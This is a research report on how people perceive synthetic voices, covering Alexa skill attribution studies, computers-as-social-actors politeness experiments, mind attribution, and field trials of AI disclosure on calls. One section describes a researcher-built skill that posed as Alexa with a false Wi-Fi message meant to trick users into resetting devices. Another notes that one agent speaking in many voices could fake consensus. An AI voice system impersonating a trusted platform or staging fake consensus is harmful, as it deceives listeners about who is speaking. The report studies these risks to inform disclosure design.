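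Many users may never decide whether they are talking to a machine or a person. Natale argues in a working paper on voice assistants that these products don't require users to decide, and "require them just to talk." If so, a user who is asked "Who were you talking to?" may sincerely give an answer that she made up on the spot.

### Outside services that speak as Alexa

Hardly anyone correctly identifies who is speaking through some synthetic voices, even though there is a definite answer. In *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?*, Major, Huang and colleagues (2020) studied "skills", the apps people open on Alexa by voice. Amazon provides some functions itself, and by 2019 outside developers had added at least 47,000 skills. Alexa didn't announce when an outside skill had taken over, and the voice generally stayed the same.

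The researchers surveyed 237 people, 103 of them students at a US university and 134 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Before any explanation, 62.4% agreed that "everything Alexa says is programmed by Amazon." Participants then watched a video in which a user opened a bedtime-story skill, which asked for his name, and he answered "Benji." The researchers had built the skill as outside developers, so both they and Amazon would have learned the name, but 41.4% of participants thought only Amazon had.

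Major and colleagues then explained the difference between Amazon's functions and outside skills, and excluded 51 people who failed questions that checked their attention and understanding. The remaining 237 watched five more exchanges and said whether each involved Amazon or an outsider. Most correctly credited Amazon with a joke. For the outside skills, their accuracy varied enormously:

- 79.7% recognised the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as an outside skill.
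- 33.3% recognised a skill that gave baseball scores.
- 3.0% recognised a skill that offered to switch on parental controls, which the researchers had built to sound like part of Alexa.

People who guessed at random would have done better than 3%. Participants seem to have assumed that anything in Alexa's voice came from Amazon unless they had reason to think otherwise. They needed strong evidence to answer "outsider", and a shared voice gave them almost none. *Jeopardy!* opened with the voice of its host, Alex Trebek, and Major and colleagues suggest that the change of voice helped people recognize that it wasn't Amazon's. That fits the earlier experiments, although Americans also know that Amazon doesn't make *Jeopardy!*, regardless of the voice.

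Participants were no better at judging system messages. The researchers wrote a false one telling the user that the device had lost its Wi-Fi connection and that she should hold down a button to reconnect, which would in fact have reset the device. The message seemed real to 88.6% of participants. One student said it sounded official, and another claimed to have "heard this one before", although the researchers had made it up. The Echo has a light that changes colour for some of Amazon's own functions, but nobody mentioned it when explaining their answers.

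Major and colleagues were surprised that Alexa owners often did worse than other people. In their data, about 69% of owners believed that Amazon programmed everything Alexa says, compared with about 56% of non-owners. Experience might teach people that one voice means one company, but some of the difference may come from how the researchers recruited people. Of the 122 owners, 101 came from Mechanical Turk, as did all 41 frequent users, while most non-owners were students. The paper's statistical tests show that the students and the online workers answered this question differently, although Major and colleagues misread the results as showing the opposite.

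Participants in that survey watched somebody else use the device. In *Hey Alexa, Who Am I Talking to?*, active Alexa users tried real skills themselves through Amazon's app, and most still assumed that Amazon had developed the third-party ones. Both studies describe Alexa as it worked some years ago, but the same difficulty will arise wherever a company lets other people's software speak in its voice.

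### Shared voices and extra voices

If listeners count speakers by counting voices, they will miscount whenever the number of voices differs from the number of agents. Several agents that share one voice will sound like one speaker. Suppose a hospital's agent phones a patient about her procedure, then transfers her to a pharmacy's agent that uses the same voice. She may tell the pharmacy things she meant only for the hospital. She may also assume the second agent knows what she told the first, and so not repeat that she takes insulin.

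A patient who talks to a hospital's voice agent and a pharmacy's may later struggle to remember which one told her what. If the pharmacy's agent gives her bad advice, she may stop trusting the hospital's.

When one agent uses several voices, people can make the opposite error and hear several speakers. The patient could hear one voice recommend an extra test and a second voice agree, and feel that she has had two opinions. If one model wrote both lines, the second voice adds no evidence. Nass (1992), in *Computers Are Social Actors*, described using voice to create "low-overhead agents", and Lee and Nass later recommended multiple synthetic voices to designers as a very cheap way to make reviews more persuasive. Using five voices for honest reviews by five customers is accurate, but the same technique could make one seller's opinion sound like the opinion of many people.

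An obvious remedy is to give each organisation its own voice. Major and colleagues suggest either that or a chime when a new skill takes over, which Google's speaker already had, and *Hey Alexa, Who Am I Talking to?* describes tests of several spoken indicators that would benefit users. When Sabir and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Alexa users about privacy, participants strongly favoured warnings about the data that a skill collects by voice. These measures make conversation less smooth, which is presumably why companies have been reluctant to adopt them. A chime also signals only that something has changed. The listener has to know what it means, and she still can't tell from it which company she is now talking to.

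### Causing, authorising and answering for the words

Mistakes about the speaker matter most when the speaker has said something false or harmful and somebody has to put it right. "Who is responsible?" can then mean three things. One is what caused the words, which could be a programmer's script, a model's choice or a misheard question. Another is who authorised the voice to speak, and within what limits. The third is who must answer for the words by explaining them, correcting them and perhaps paying for the damage. (What the law requires of companies is a matter for a later section.)

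When a nurse gives her own opinion, the first question is easy to answer and the other two are nearly as easy. With synthetic voices, the three answers often differ from one another. The last column of this table is a moral judgement that some readers will dispute.

| Case | What caused the words? | Who authorised the voice? | Who should answer for them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital's agent gives a patient the wrong time to stop eating | The model's error | The hospital, though it never approved this instruction | The hospital, which may then turn to its supplier |
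| An outside skill plays a false system message in Alexa's voice | The developer's script | Amazon allowed the skill to speak, but not to pose as Amazon | The developer first, and Amazon for lending its voice |
| A fraudster uses a clone of a woman's voice to ask for money | The fraudster's script | Nobody with any right to do so | The fraudster, and not the woman |
| A person repeats aloud the words that a program feeds her | The program's choice of words | Whoever set up the arrangement | Whoever set it up, and the speaker if she knew the words were harmful |

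In *A truly human interface*, Corti and Gillespie (2015) had people in a laboratory talk face to face with someone who repeated a chatbot's words as they came. The researchers call this speaker an "echoborg". Anyone offended by a remark would naturally direct their anger at the person in front of them, even though the chatbot had chosen the words.

Research on source orientation suggests whom listeners might blame for a mistake, but only indirectly. Lee and Nass measured how much people liked books, and Major and colleagues measured whom people took to be behind a skill. Neither team asked about blame. If listeners blame the company whose voice they hear, a user whom the false Wi-Fi message tricked into resetting her Echo would blame Amazon. She would be wrong about where the words came from, since an outside developer wrote them, but she would have some reason to blame Amazon, which authorised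 that developer to use Alexa's voice.

A user might also blame herself for what a skill says. Almost any phrase could be a skill's name and so open it, yet 54.8% of the people Major and colleagues surveyed thought that "please go away" could not. A user who says this to Alexa in irritation may open a third-party skill without knowing it. She has helped to cause whatever it says next, but it would be a stretch to say she authorised it.

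Other users might blame "Alexa", as if the assistant were a person. Sundar and Nass found that people respond to the computer itself, which makes this plausible in the heat of the moment. But the blame shouldn't stay there, because the assistant can produce an apology but can't pay for a cancelled procedure or change the hospital's guidelines. People may well see this once they have calmed down. Our patient could snap at the voice on Monday and address her written complaint to the hospital on Tuesday, so an experiment on blame would need to ask about it at both times. It would also need to ask separately about cause, authorisation and answerability, because "whose fault was it?" combines all three.

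The closest evidence is about annoyance with advertisements. In *Should Siri be a Source or Medium for Ads?* (2022), 264 people considered scenarios in which Siri either advertised something itself or delivered an advertisement by a human spokesperson. Those who used assistants mainly for information felt less in control when Siri was the source, and resisted the advertisement as a result. Those who valued an assistant's companionship had a better experience when Siri was the source. An assistant's maker therefore has some reason to present it as a messenger to the first group and as the speaker to the second, although in both cases the maker decides whether to carry the advertisement.

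Human supervisors can attract blame that belongs elsewhere. In the product Foroudian describes, a supervisor watches up to four AI-led calls. If the AI misinforms a customer while she is attending to another call, she didn't choose the words and had little chance to stop them. The customer may still be furious with her when she comes on the line to apologise, because she is the first human he has heard. The company that gave her four calls to watch at once is more responsible for the mistake than she is.

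## Why people respond socially to computer voices

A patient may thank a hospital's voice agent, apologise for interrupting it and rate it generously at the end of the call. These are social responses, meaning behaviour towards a machine that follows rules people apply to one another. People respond this way even when they know they are dealing with a machine, so the patient's behaviour does not show that she took the agent for a person.

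The best-known account of this behaviour is *The Media Equation*, in which Reeves and Nass (1996) argued that people's dealings with computers, television and new media are "fundamentally social and natural". The part of their thesis about computers is called "computers are social actors", or CASA. According to CASA, people follow the same social rules with computers as with each other, mostly without noticing. This does not imply that computers have feelings.

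Reeves and Nass tested whether people respond socially to computers by adapting experiments on how people treat each other. They took a finding, such as that people like those who flatter them, and replaced one of the people with a computer. They then made the same change to the original experiment and ran the new version. If the results matched, they concluded that the rule applied to computers too. By 1996 they counted 35 studies in support of their wider thesis about media.

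Results with computers sometimes match research on people only in part. Psychologists can make people feel like a team by giving them a shared name or by making their results depend on each other. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) tried both methods with 56 students, who ranked 12 items by their usefulness for surviving in a desert and exchanged ideas with a computer. Students who expected to receive the same evaluation as the computer felt more like its teammates and moved their rankings closer to its own. Calling the pair the "blue team" had no effect, although team names had worked in research on people. Students whose evaluation depended on the computer also had a practical reason to listen to it, whether or not they thought of it as a teammate.

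### The politeness experiment

In the most famous of these experiments, Reeves and Nass tested whether people would evaluate a computer more kindly when that same computer asked for the evaluation. People show this kind of politeness to each other. A mayor who asks voters "How am I doing?" will hear kinder answers than a pollster who asks about the mayor.

Twenty-two experienced computer users each used a computer that showed only text and buttons. It taught them 20 facts about Americans, tested them, and then displayed praise for its own teaching. Half of them evaluated the computer on that same computer, and the other half used another one across the room.

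People who stayed at the same computer rated it more positively on 20 of the 22 adjectives, and their answers varied less. Reeves and Nass saw the smaller variation as another sign of politeness, since honest opinions differ more than polite ones. When they explained the result, every participant denied ever changing an answer to be polite to a computer.

In a second experiment, people also gave less favourable evaluations on a paper questionnaire than on the computer that had taught them. A third experiment used recorded human speech instead of text. People gave more favourable evaluations when the same voice on the same computer asked for them than when a different voice on a different computer did, or when they answered on paper. The voices and boxes experiment described earlier varied the voice and the computer separately. The voices made people no more polite than text had, so these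 results are not evidence that speech has a special effect.

### Does politeness show what people believe?

Someone who hears a patient thank a voice agent might reason like this:

1. She is polite to the voice.
2. People owe politeness to persons, not to machines.
3. So she believes the voice is a person.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the second premise is about manners and the conclusion is about her state of mind. The argument also needs the premise that people are polite only when they believe they owe politeness, which is false. A diner who answers "You too" when the waiter says "Enjoy your meal" doesn't believe the waiter is about to eat.

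In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) argue that people respond socially to computers out of habit. People have practised politeness and reciprocity so often that a few familiar cues trigger these responses before they consider whether the behaviour is appropriate. Nass and Moon also describe mindlessness that doesn't involve manners, such as people thinking that a television set presented as a specialist showed better content than one presented as a generalist.

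Reeves and Nass didn't think their participants had mistaken a computer for a person either. They wrote that such mistakes are rare, and that people respond socially even when they know it is inappropriate. But they also wrote that "it is belief, not disbelief, that is automatic", which suggests that people do believe, at least for a moment. If "belief" means only whatever state produces the polite behaviour, the claim is true by definition, and we can't infer from it what the patient would say if someone asked her who had called, or whether she would ask the voice to fetch a colleague.

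Belief can also be a matter of degree. Etzrodt and Engesser designed a scale on which people can place voice agents such as Siri and Alexa anywhere between a thing and a person. A patient who chose a point near the middle would not be making the same mistake as one who thought a nurse had phoned.

#### Other reasons to be polite

Habit is only one possible explanation. The table lists several others, with a result that would help to tell each one apart.

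| Explanation | Why does she thank the voice? | What would support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief | She thinks a person is speaking | She stops when she learns that it is a machine |
| Social habit | Familiar cues set off a routine | She carries on after learning this, but less when she stops to think |
| People behind the machine | She is thanking its makers, or staff who may read the transcript | She stops if she is sure that nobody will see her words |
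| Pretence | She is playing along | She says so when asked |
| Ordinary language | Courtesies come with talking in full sentences | She is as polite in typing as in speech |
| Wish to be understood | She copies the style of whatever she is talking to | She drops the style when the conversation ends |
| Habits learned from machines | This is how she has learned to talk to assistants | Her manner depends on her experience with them |

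Reeves and Nass rejected the idea that people were being polite to the programmer. Nobody reported thinking about one, and the people who used two computers assumed that the same person had programmed both, so politeness to a programmer should have carried over to the second machine. The second argument is better because the first relies on people's reports of their own thoughts, and Reeves and Nass had already decided that people couldn't report their own politeness accurately. If participants were wrong to deny being polite, they could also have been wrong to deny thinking of a programmer. Reeves and Nass also dismissed pretence because nobody said they were making believe, and the same objection applies.

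Researchers also disagree about whether social responses involve seeing human qualities in a machine. Nass and Moon argued that anthropomorphism couldn't explain their findings. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, treat it as part of the explanation and distinguish a mindful form from a mindless one. The University of Florida's *The Psychological Mechanisms Behind Users’ Social Response to Emerging Technologies* describes mindful anthropomorphism as a sincere, considered belief that a thing has human characteristics, and reports that earlier findings about which form drives social responses are mixed. Both forms could occur on one call. Our patient might thank the agent out of habit and then, on reflection, decide that it had shown her patience.

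### A failed replication

In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) reports that nobody had directly repeated the politeness experiment in almost 30 years. She repeated it with 132 people in the Netherlands, following the original scripts. As before, the computer showed only text and called itself "this computer" instead of "I". Seventy-four people evaluated the computer on that same machine, and 58 evaluated it on an identical one in the next room.

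| Average rating of the computer | Same computer asks | Different computer asks |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Heyselaar's replication | 5.7 | 5.7 |

Heyselaar did not find the effect. The original study had only about ten people in each group, and its statistics imply a difference of roughly 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for a study of politeness. Heyselaar had an 80% chance of detecting an effect less than a third that size. Her results are compatible with a small effect in either direction (a 95% interval from about −0.4 to +0.3 standard deviations), but not with one close to the original.

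Ratings given on the same computer were almost identical in the two studies, but only the earlier study found harsher ratings given on the second machine. Comparing ratings from different countries and decades is risky, but this pattern doesn't seem to show that people have become ruder to computers. Heyselaar suggests that some of her participants may have been polite on both machines because they assumed the two were connected.

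Her preferred explanation is novelty. Computers that praised themselves were new to people in the early 1990s, and she argues that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. She cites other studies that fit this idea. Children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage faded after three weeks, and people's enthusiasm for a chatbot friend faded over a similar period.

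Heyselaar tested only one old technology, so the replication can't show that novelty was the reason. Perhaps the original effect was always much smaller than it looked, since a study with ten people per group produces a significant result only when the measured difference happens to be large. The replication's result still counts against the claim that everyone automatically responds socially to media regardless of experience.

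Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, had already proposed a different role for experience. They agree that people often follow scripts, remembered sequences of behaviour for familiar situations such as ordering a beer. But they argue that people who have spent years with computers and voice assistants also learn scripts specific to "media agents", technologies with enough social cues to seem like a source of conversation. A person can follow one of these scripts as mindlessly as the rules for talking to a neighbour, so behaviour that looks unsocial might be as automatic as politeness.

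This would explain why a caller barks "billing" at an automated menu without feeling rude. It also suggests that if the next voice is a human worker who sounds flat and reads from a script, the caller may bark at him too, without having decided that he is a machine.

The proposal explains conflicting results, but perhaps too easily, because a researcher could credit a human script whenever people are polite to a machine and a media script whenever they aren't. To test it, she would have to predict which script each user had learned, for example from how long they had owned a smart speaker, and how their behavior would differ. Nass and Moon's account has a similar gap, because it holds that a machine needs "enough cues" to set off a social response, and Gambino and colleagues point out that nobody has defined "enough".

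### Same words, different label

If people always treated computers like people, they would respond the same way whichever they thought they were dealing with. Shechtman and Horowitz tested this in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, using the scripted text conversations described earlier, in which 130 students discussed the desert survival task with a supposed program or person.

The students wrote about 25% more words per message to the supposed person than to the supposed program (34.9 against 27.9). They also made over four times as many remarks that the researchers classed as relational or hostile, such as compliments, advice, personal disclosures and sarcasm (11.9 against 2.8 per conversation). Longer messages explain little of this difference, because over the 12 messages each student wrote, the rate was still about 2.8 such remarks per hundred words to the person and 0.8 to the program.

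When the script was bossy, assertive students made nearly three hostile remarks on average if they thought a person was writing, and fewer than one if they thought it was a program. Anger can therefore be better evidence than politeness that someone believes they are dealing with a person.

Behaviour is some evidence of whether people believe they are talking to a person, if one looks at more than courtesies. Two coders who read the transcripts without knowing what each student had been told guessed correctly 78.7% of the time. If they were equally accurate for both groups, a guess that a student thought she was talking to a person multiplied the odds that she did by about 3.7. That is useful evidence, though weak for any one conversation. "Thank you" would be weaker evidence still if people say it almost as often to machines as to people.

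#### The same voice

In *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) gave forty students a mock job interview over loudspeakers. A man had recorded the ten questions, and the researchers flattened his intonation and distorted the sound until it could pass for either a person or a machine. They told half the students that he was a live interviewer whose voice sounded odd because of limited internet bandwidth. They told the other half that an AI program was generating the speech.

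A hidden camera filmed the students. Those who had been told that the interviewer was human spoke up to fill a silence after 47% of the questions, compared with 28% for the other group, and smiled during 13% of the questions, compared with 8%. But the two groups gave the interviewer similar ratings for competence, likability and intelligence. Being accepted or rejected for the job affected several of the ratings, but what the students had been told about the interviewer did not.

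This result is harder to interpret because most of the students in the "human" group probably doubted that they were dealing with a human, at least when the researchers asked them afterwards. On a scale from 0 to 1, belief averaged only 0.35 in that group, compared with 0.90 in the computer group. With 20 people in each group, those averages are consistent with 7 believers in the "human" group and 18 in the computer group.

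Aharoni and Fridlund infer that these students still classified the interviewer as human for the purposes of the conversation. But the seven believers might have produced most of the difference, or the doubters may have been polite in case somebody was listening, which is reasonable for a person who thinks there is a one-in-three chance of it. Such caution explains the smiles less well, because the students thought the interviewer could only hear them. They may have smiled out of a habit that the label helped trigger, as people do on the telephone.

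The evidence is modest. The researchers had planned to compare seven kinds of behaviour but could analyse only two, because the other measures were unreliable or had awkward distributions. They also had too few participants to rule out differences in the ratings.

A "human" label doesn't always make behaviour more social. In *Top-down effects of apparent humanness on vocal alignment*, Zellou and Cohn studied how far people shift their pronunciation towards a voice they have just heard. Participants heard either human or text-to-speech voices, paired with pictures of people or Amazon Echo speakers. They matched the vowel lengths of the synthetic voices more closely when they saw a device than when they saw a person. They matched a voice less whenever the picture didn't fit it.

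A synthetic voice with a human picture did not produce more matching, as it should have if belief in a person simply increased social behaviour. Perhaps the mismatch between voice and picture distracted people or made them suspicious. Snoddy and colleagues also found little effect in their memory experiment when they changed only the label on a synthetic voice. Labels seem to matter most when people can believe them and when a person would have some use for the response, as an interviewer does for an answer.

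### Politeness to voice assistants

Heyselaar's failure to replicate the effect on a desktop computer leaves open whether people are polite to a smart speaker, which talks and is a more recent arrival in most homes. Schneider (2022), in *Voice Assistants are Social Actors*, ran four laboratory experiments with 407 people to find out:

- In the politeness experiment, people evaluated a smart speaker more kindly on the device itself than on a separate computer.
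- In the second, people behaved more helpfully towards a speaker after the experiment had made them depend on each other as a team.
- In the third, people applied gender stereotypes to a speaker because of its voice, and the voice also affected how far they conformed to it.
- In the last, people gave more help to a speaker that had helped them earlier, though this depended partly on their personality.

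Schneider concludes that voice assistants are social actors. The results suggest that at least part of the CASA thesis still holds for devices newer than the desktop computer, and three of the four experiments had at least 100 participants. But people may have seemed polite because they soften their opinions whenever they have to say them aloud instead of clicking on a rating at a computer. Heyselaar left the paper questionnaire out of her replication because of a similar worry. A better comparison would use two smart speakers, with one asking participants about the other.

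How human a voice sounds may also matter. Lombard and Xu list a human-sounding voice among the "primary" cues, each of which they think is enough to evoke a social response, and a machine-sounding voice among the weaker "secondary" ones. This is hard to reconcile with Reeves and Nass's finding that recorded human speech made people no more polite than plain text did, though those experiments were small and may have missed a difference.

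*Communication style adaptation in human-computer interaction* (Horstmann, Strathmann and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 133 people talked to a voice assistant that was either polite or not, and either machine-like or natural. People adapted their own speech to both aspects of its style, but the adaptation was gone when they moved on to another conversation.

Horstmann and colleagues compared two explanations for why people copy an assistant's polite style. If the assistant's polite phrases bring similar phrases to mind, the effect could last into the next conversation. If people adjust their speech so that a particular partner will understand them, the effect should stop when the partner changes. The effect did stop, which fits the idea that people copy an assistant's style because it works, although a very brief reminder effect could produce the same result. People who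 respond politely to a polite machine do not necessarily feel any obligation towards it.

The assistant's style didn't affect how people evaluated it, so the researchers infer that people adapted their wording unconsciously. That inference goes a little too far, because a person can knowingly choose her words to suit a machine and still have no opinion about its style.

### Hearing a mind in a voice

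Even someone who knows that a voice is artificial may feel that something behind it thinks or cares. Psychologists call this mind attribution and often divide it into agency, the apparent capacity to reason, plan and act, and experience, the apparent capacity to feel things such as pain or fear. A patient could think that a voice agent had cleverly worked out a new timetable for her insulin without thinking it felt sorry for her. Elsewhere in this report, agency means what a speaker can really choose and do, but here it means the capacity a listener attributes to the speaker.

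Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI induced dehumanization*, found that people attributed less of a mind to autonomous agents they saw as having only high cognitive ability. This suggests that a warm tone could do more than a correct answer to make a machine seem to have a mind, although the study was not about voices.

*Mistaking Minds and Machines* (Schroeder and Epley, 2016) reports four experiments in which people either read a text or heard it aloud, then judged whether a human or a computer had created it. They were more likely to say "human" when they heard it. Watching a silent, subtitled video of a person performing the script made no difference. The effect of hearing the text disappeared when the researchers removed natural features of speech, such as changes in pace and intonation.

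In Goffman's terms, these people judged the author by the animator, although a human voice can also read out a computer's script. The mistake is understandable because people who are making up their own words slow down for difficult thoughts and stress what matters to them, so their delivery normally reveals something about their thinking.

Modern text-to-speech can make even a dull script sound as if somebody is thinking it through, so sounding thoughtful no longer depends on thinking. If Schroeder and Epley's result holds for current voices, a patient who hears natural pauses may credit the agent with thought that didn't go into the script or the reply.

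People can also fail to recognise another person's mind. Chicago Booth describes dehumanisation as regarding people as though they lacked normal human capacities to think or feel. Most research on how speech affects this judgement concerns human speakers. *The sound of intellect* predicts that a person's speech reveals her capacity for thought. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Hearing an Opinion Spoken Aloud Humanizes the Person Behind It*, Schroeder suggests that natural variation in tone may convey how thoughtful a speaker is. A call-centre worker who has to read every sentence in the same bright tone loses much of that variation, so customers may think less of his mind even if they never doubt that he is human.

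Whether people think a machine has a mind may also affect which decisions they are willing to leave to it. Bigman (2018) investigated whether people dislike machines making moral decisions partly because machines seem to lack a human mind. If so, a thoughtful-sounding voice might make people more comfortable with a machine's decision without improving the decision.

Most of this research predates voice agents that run on large language models, and recent studies provide only indirect evidence about such agents. The trust ratings in the 2025 study by Lavan and colleagues are inconclusive because a voice can sound trustworthy without seeming to have a mind, and because the listeners didn't converse with it.

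In the 2026 map-drawing study by Crompton and colleagues, people rated the two partners' directions differently but spoke to both about equally often. Students in Aharoni and Fridlund's study behaved differently towards the two interviewers but rated them alike. The studies differ in many ways, but together they give good reason not to infer callers' opinions from their behaviour, or the reverse.

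## What disclosure does to listeners

Disclosure means telling a listener that a voice or speaker is artificial. The hospital's agent might open its call with "This is an automated assistant", and that sentence could fail in several ways. The patient may miss it because she is shutting a door. She may hear it but misunderstand, and think the assistant is about to put her through to a nurse. She may understand it on Monday but forget it by Thursday. Or she may remember it but act as she would have without it.

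Researchers need different evidence for each of these effects. A caller who hangs up right after a disclosure has probably noticed and understood it, but one who stays on the line may have missed it or may not mind. People who can't recall a disclosure afterwards may have missed it or forgotten it, as in the experiment with labelled texts described earlier. Field experiments mostly measure what people do, because companies already record sales and hang-ups.

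### Calls with and without a disclosure

In an early field experiment, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from human workers or from chatbots that followed a tight structure. Chatbots that did not disclose their identity sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When a chatbot disclosed its identity before the conversation, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

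That figure is a poor guide to how people would react today. Few people had talked with a capable AI at the time, and the effect was weaker among customers who had some experience of AI. The effect was also weaker when the disclosure came later. Late disclosure does little for customers who have already decided, though companies may find it tempting.

A more recent experiment found a much smaller negative effect. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, had a chatbot phone 11,000 truck drivers in 2022 or earlier for YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches drivers with loads. When the chatbot introduced itself as the company's AI customer service, the share of drivers who responded fell by about 11 percentage points, from roughly 85%. According to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design*, drivers who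 heard this introduction were more likely to hang up.

Disclosure made no clear difference to how many drivers were interested in taking the load (an estimated change of +0.8 percentage points, 95% interval −2.4 to +4.0). This analysis includes the same number of calls as the analysis of responses, so it seems to count drivers who didn't respond as uninterested. If so, most of the drivers who hung up because of the disclosure would have turned the load down anyway.

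It is less certain what the drivers understood. In a sample call from Xu and colleagues' online appendix, the chatbot says it is an AI, and its next line is "I am the dispatcher". A driver could reasonably conclude that the AI had transferred the call to a person.

Other drivers heard a chatbot that said things like "uh" and "mm-hmm", and for them disclosure lowered the response rate by only about 5.5 points, half as much as with the plain chatbot. Xu and colleagues suggest that humanlike speech builds trust, and drivers did reveal more to the chatbots that used it. But the hesitations may also have made the disclosure less believable, since a voice that calls itself an AI and then says "uh" gives mixed signals. Response rates can't show whether the drivers believed they were talking to an AI.

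### When the machine is obvious

Two larger studies compared human callers with AI callers that people could tell were artificial. They show how people behave when they know a caller is an AI, but they can't isolate the effect of disclosure because neither included an AI that passed as human.

In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with a voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent, called Anna AI, said at the start that it was artificial. Applicants knew that human recruiters would review every interview and make every hiring decision. The main comparison covers 53,660 applications, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026).

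Recruiters had expected the AI to do worse, but 9.73% of applicants in the AI group received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those with a human interviewer. The AI group was also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. These figures include everyone who left the process, including the 5% who ended the AI interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine. Applicants found the AI less natural, but those it interviewed were about as willing to recommend the firm to a friend and reported gender discrimination less often (3.3% compared with 6.0%). When applicants could choose, 78% picked the AI.

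Applicants had good reasons to put up with Anna. They wanted the job, whereas the customers of Luo and colleagues had not asked anyone to call. They also knew that a person would make the decision. The AI was good at its task too, since its interviews covered more topics and drew out more of what recruiters wanted to know. (After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm.)

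AI debt collectors did much worse than human ones. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a Chinese online lender whose AI callers had an obviously synthetic voice. The lender randomly assigned some of its overdue borrowers either to human callers throughout or to AI callers until the fifth day after the due date, when humans took over. By that day, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money than the humans. The human callers who took over soon closed most of the gap, but 0.8 points remained after a month and hardly shrank over the next eleven months.

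The lender also kept the AI permanently on debts with no more than 300 yuan (about $42) outstanding. Choi and colleagues compared debts just below this limit with debts just above it, which went to human callers within days. The AI had collected 9 points less after a month and 5 points less after a year.

Borrowers were no quicker to hang up on the AI than on human callers in the first ten seconds. But the share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with the AI, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word. Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise to a machine feels less binding. If so, a patient might promise a voice agent that she will stop eating at midnight and then eat anyway. However, the AI callers were also less skilled than the human ones. They sorted everything borrowers said into seven categories, and their conversations were about half a minute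 shorter, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with what borrowers believed.

Knowing that a voice is artificial can also change how people judge the rest of the conversation. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI interviewers for research surveys, cites evidence that people may be less patient with pauses once they know they are talking to an AI. They might assume that a person who paused for as long was thinking.

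### What 47 listeners can show

Erscoi and Kinnunen found that labelling a source as trustworthy had no significant overall effect on how well listeners detected synthetic speech. The researchers added the label "This originates from a verified source" to about half the trials at random, so it was unrelated to whether the clip was real. This label is the opposite of an AI disclosure because it reassures the listener.

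Listeners marked 3.1 percentage points more of the synthetic speech when the label was absent (standard error 2.2, 95% interval about −1 to +7). They marked only 19% of the synthetic speech overall, so a difference of 7 points would matter a great deal. The study shows that the label did not have a very large effect, but not that it had no effect.

The experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 6 points from the label, or about 13 points from the instructions, which presented the audio either as exciting new technology or as the work of an attacker. Each of these effects is 2.8 times its standard error. The experiment could detect a smaller effect from the label because every listener heard clips both with and without it, so the researchers could compare each person's responses to the two. Each person received only one version of the instructions, so the researchers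 had to compare two groups of about 23 people.

A larger sample would narrow these intervals but would not fix the other limits. Only five of the 20 clips were fully synthetic. The listeners were also unusually attentive, because the researchers kept only the 47 of 152 people who passed checks on whether they were following the task. They were looking for fakes, which may have led them to ignore the label and concentrate on the sound. But they spent about half a minute less on labeled clips, so the label may have affected how they worked without affecting what they found.

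### Five ways to tell people

The experiments on sales and freight calls tested disclosure at a single point in the call. The table covers five forms of disclosure and three listeners a designer could easily forget. Its entries are judgements based on how each form works, since no experiment seems to have compared all five.

| Form of disclosure | Someone who joins late | Someone who can't see a screen | Someone who is distracted |
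|---|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence | Misses it | Hears it | May miss it |
| Answer on request | Can ask at any time | Can ask aloud | Has to think of asking |
| Repeated reminder | Hears the next one | Hears it | Gets several chances |
| Recurring tone | Hears the next one | Hears it, but must know what it means | May hear it without thinking about it |
| Robotic voice | Hears it at once | Hears it | Would find it hard to miss |

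All five work through sound, which matters on the phone, in a car and for blind listeners. In *Signals of Provenance* (2025), a participant pointed out that a screen reader might miss a label beside a video, and wanted the notice inside the video. A blind listener could also miss a written label beside a smart speaker.

Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure By Design*, warn that people get used to repeated notices and stop noticing them, and that frequent reminders would spoil role-play and other conversations in which users want to forget they are talking to a machine. They prefer a guarantee that the system will always tell the truth when someone asks. They also considered a fixed phrase, such as "AI alert", that would make any system identify itself. But people would have to know the phrase, it would work less well for those who don't speak English, and fraudsters could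 train their systems to ignore it.

Schneier and Raghavan (2025), in *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic*, want to put the disclosure in the voice itself. They propose that companies pass all AI speech through a ring modulator, a device that multiplies the voice by a steady low tone. Multiplying two pure tones produces two new ones, at the sum and the difference of their frequencies:

cos(a) × cos(b) = ½[cos(a + b) + cos(a − b)]

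For example, if a voice has components at 200, 400 and 600 hertz, a 30-hertz tone turns them into pairs at 170 and 230, 370 and 430, and 570 and 630. The new components aren't close to whole multiples of the voice's pitch, as those of a human voice normally are, and the result is the harsh buzz of the Daleks in *Doctor Who*. Schneier and Raghavan suggest a standard tone between 30 and 80 hertz and an effect strength of at least 20%. They argue that the effect works in any language and on clips as short as a second, and that people already associate the sound with robots.

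The buzz is the best of the five for someone who joins a conversation halfway through. It might also help with the poor memory for AI sources described earlier, because listeners would hear the buzz with every instruction.

One reader who commented on the proposal found such voices grating, which would matter to anyone who listens to one all day. Schneier and Raghavan accept that scammers won't use the modulator, but they don't discuss the risk that people who learn to expect a buzz from machines may take a smooth voice as proof that the speaker is human. That would make a scammer's cloned voice more convincing.

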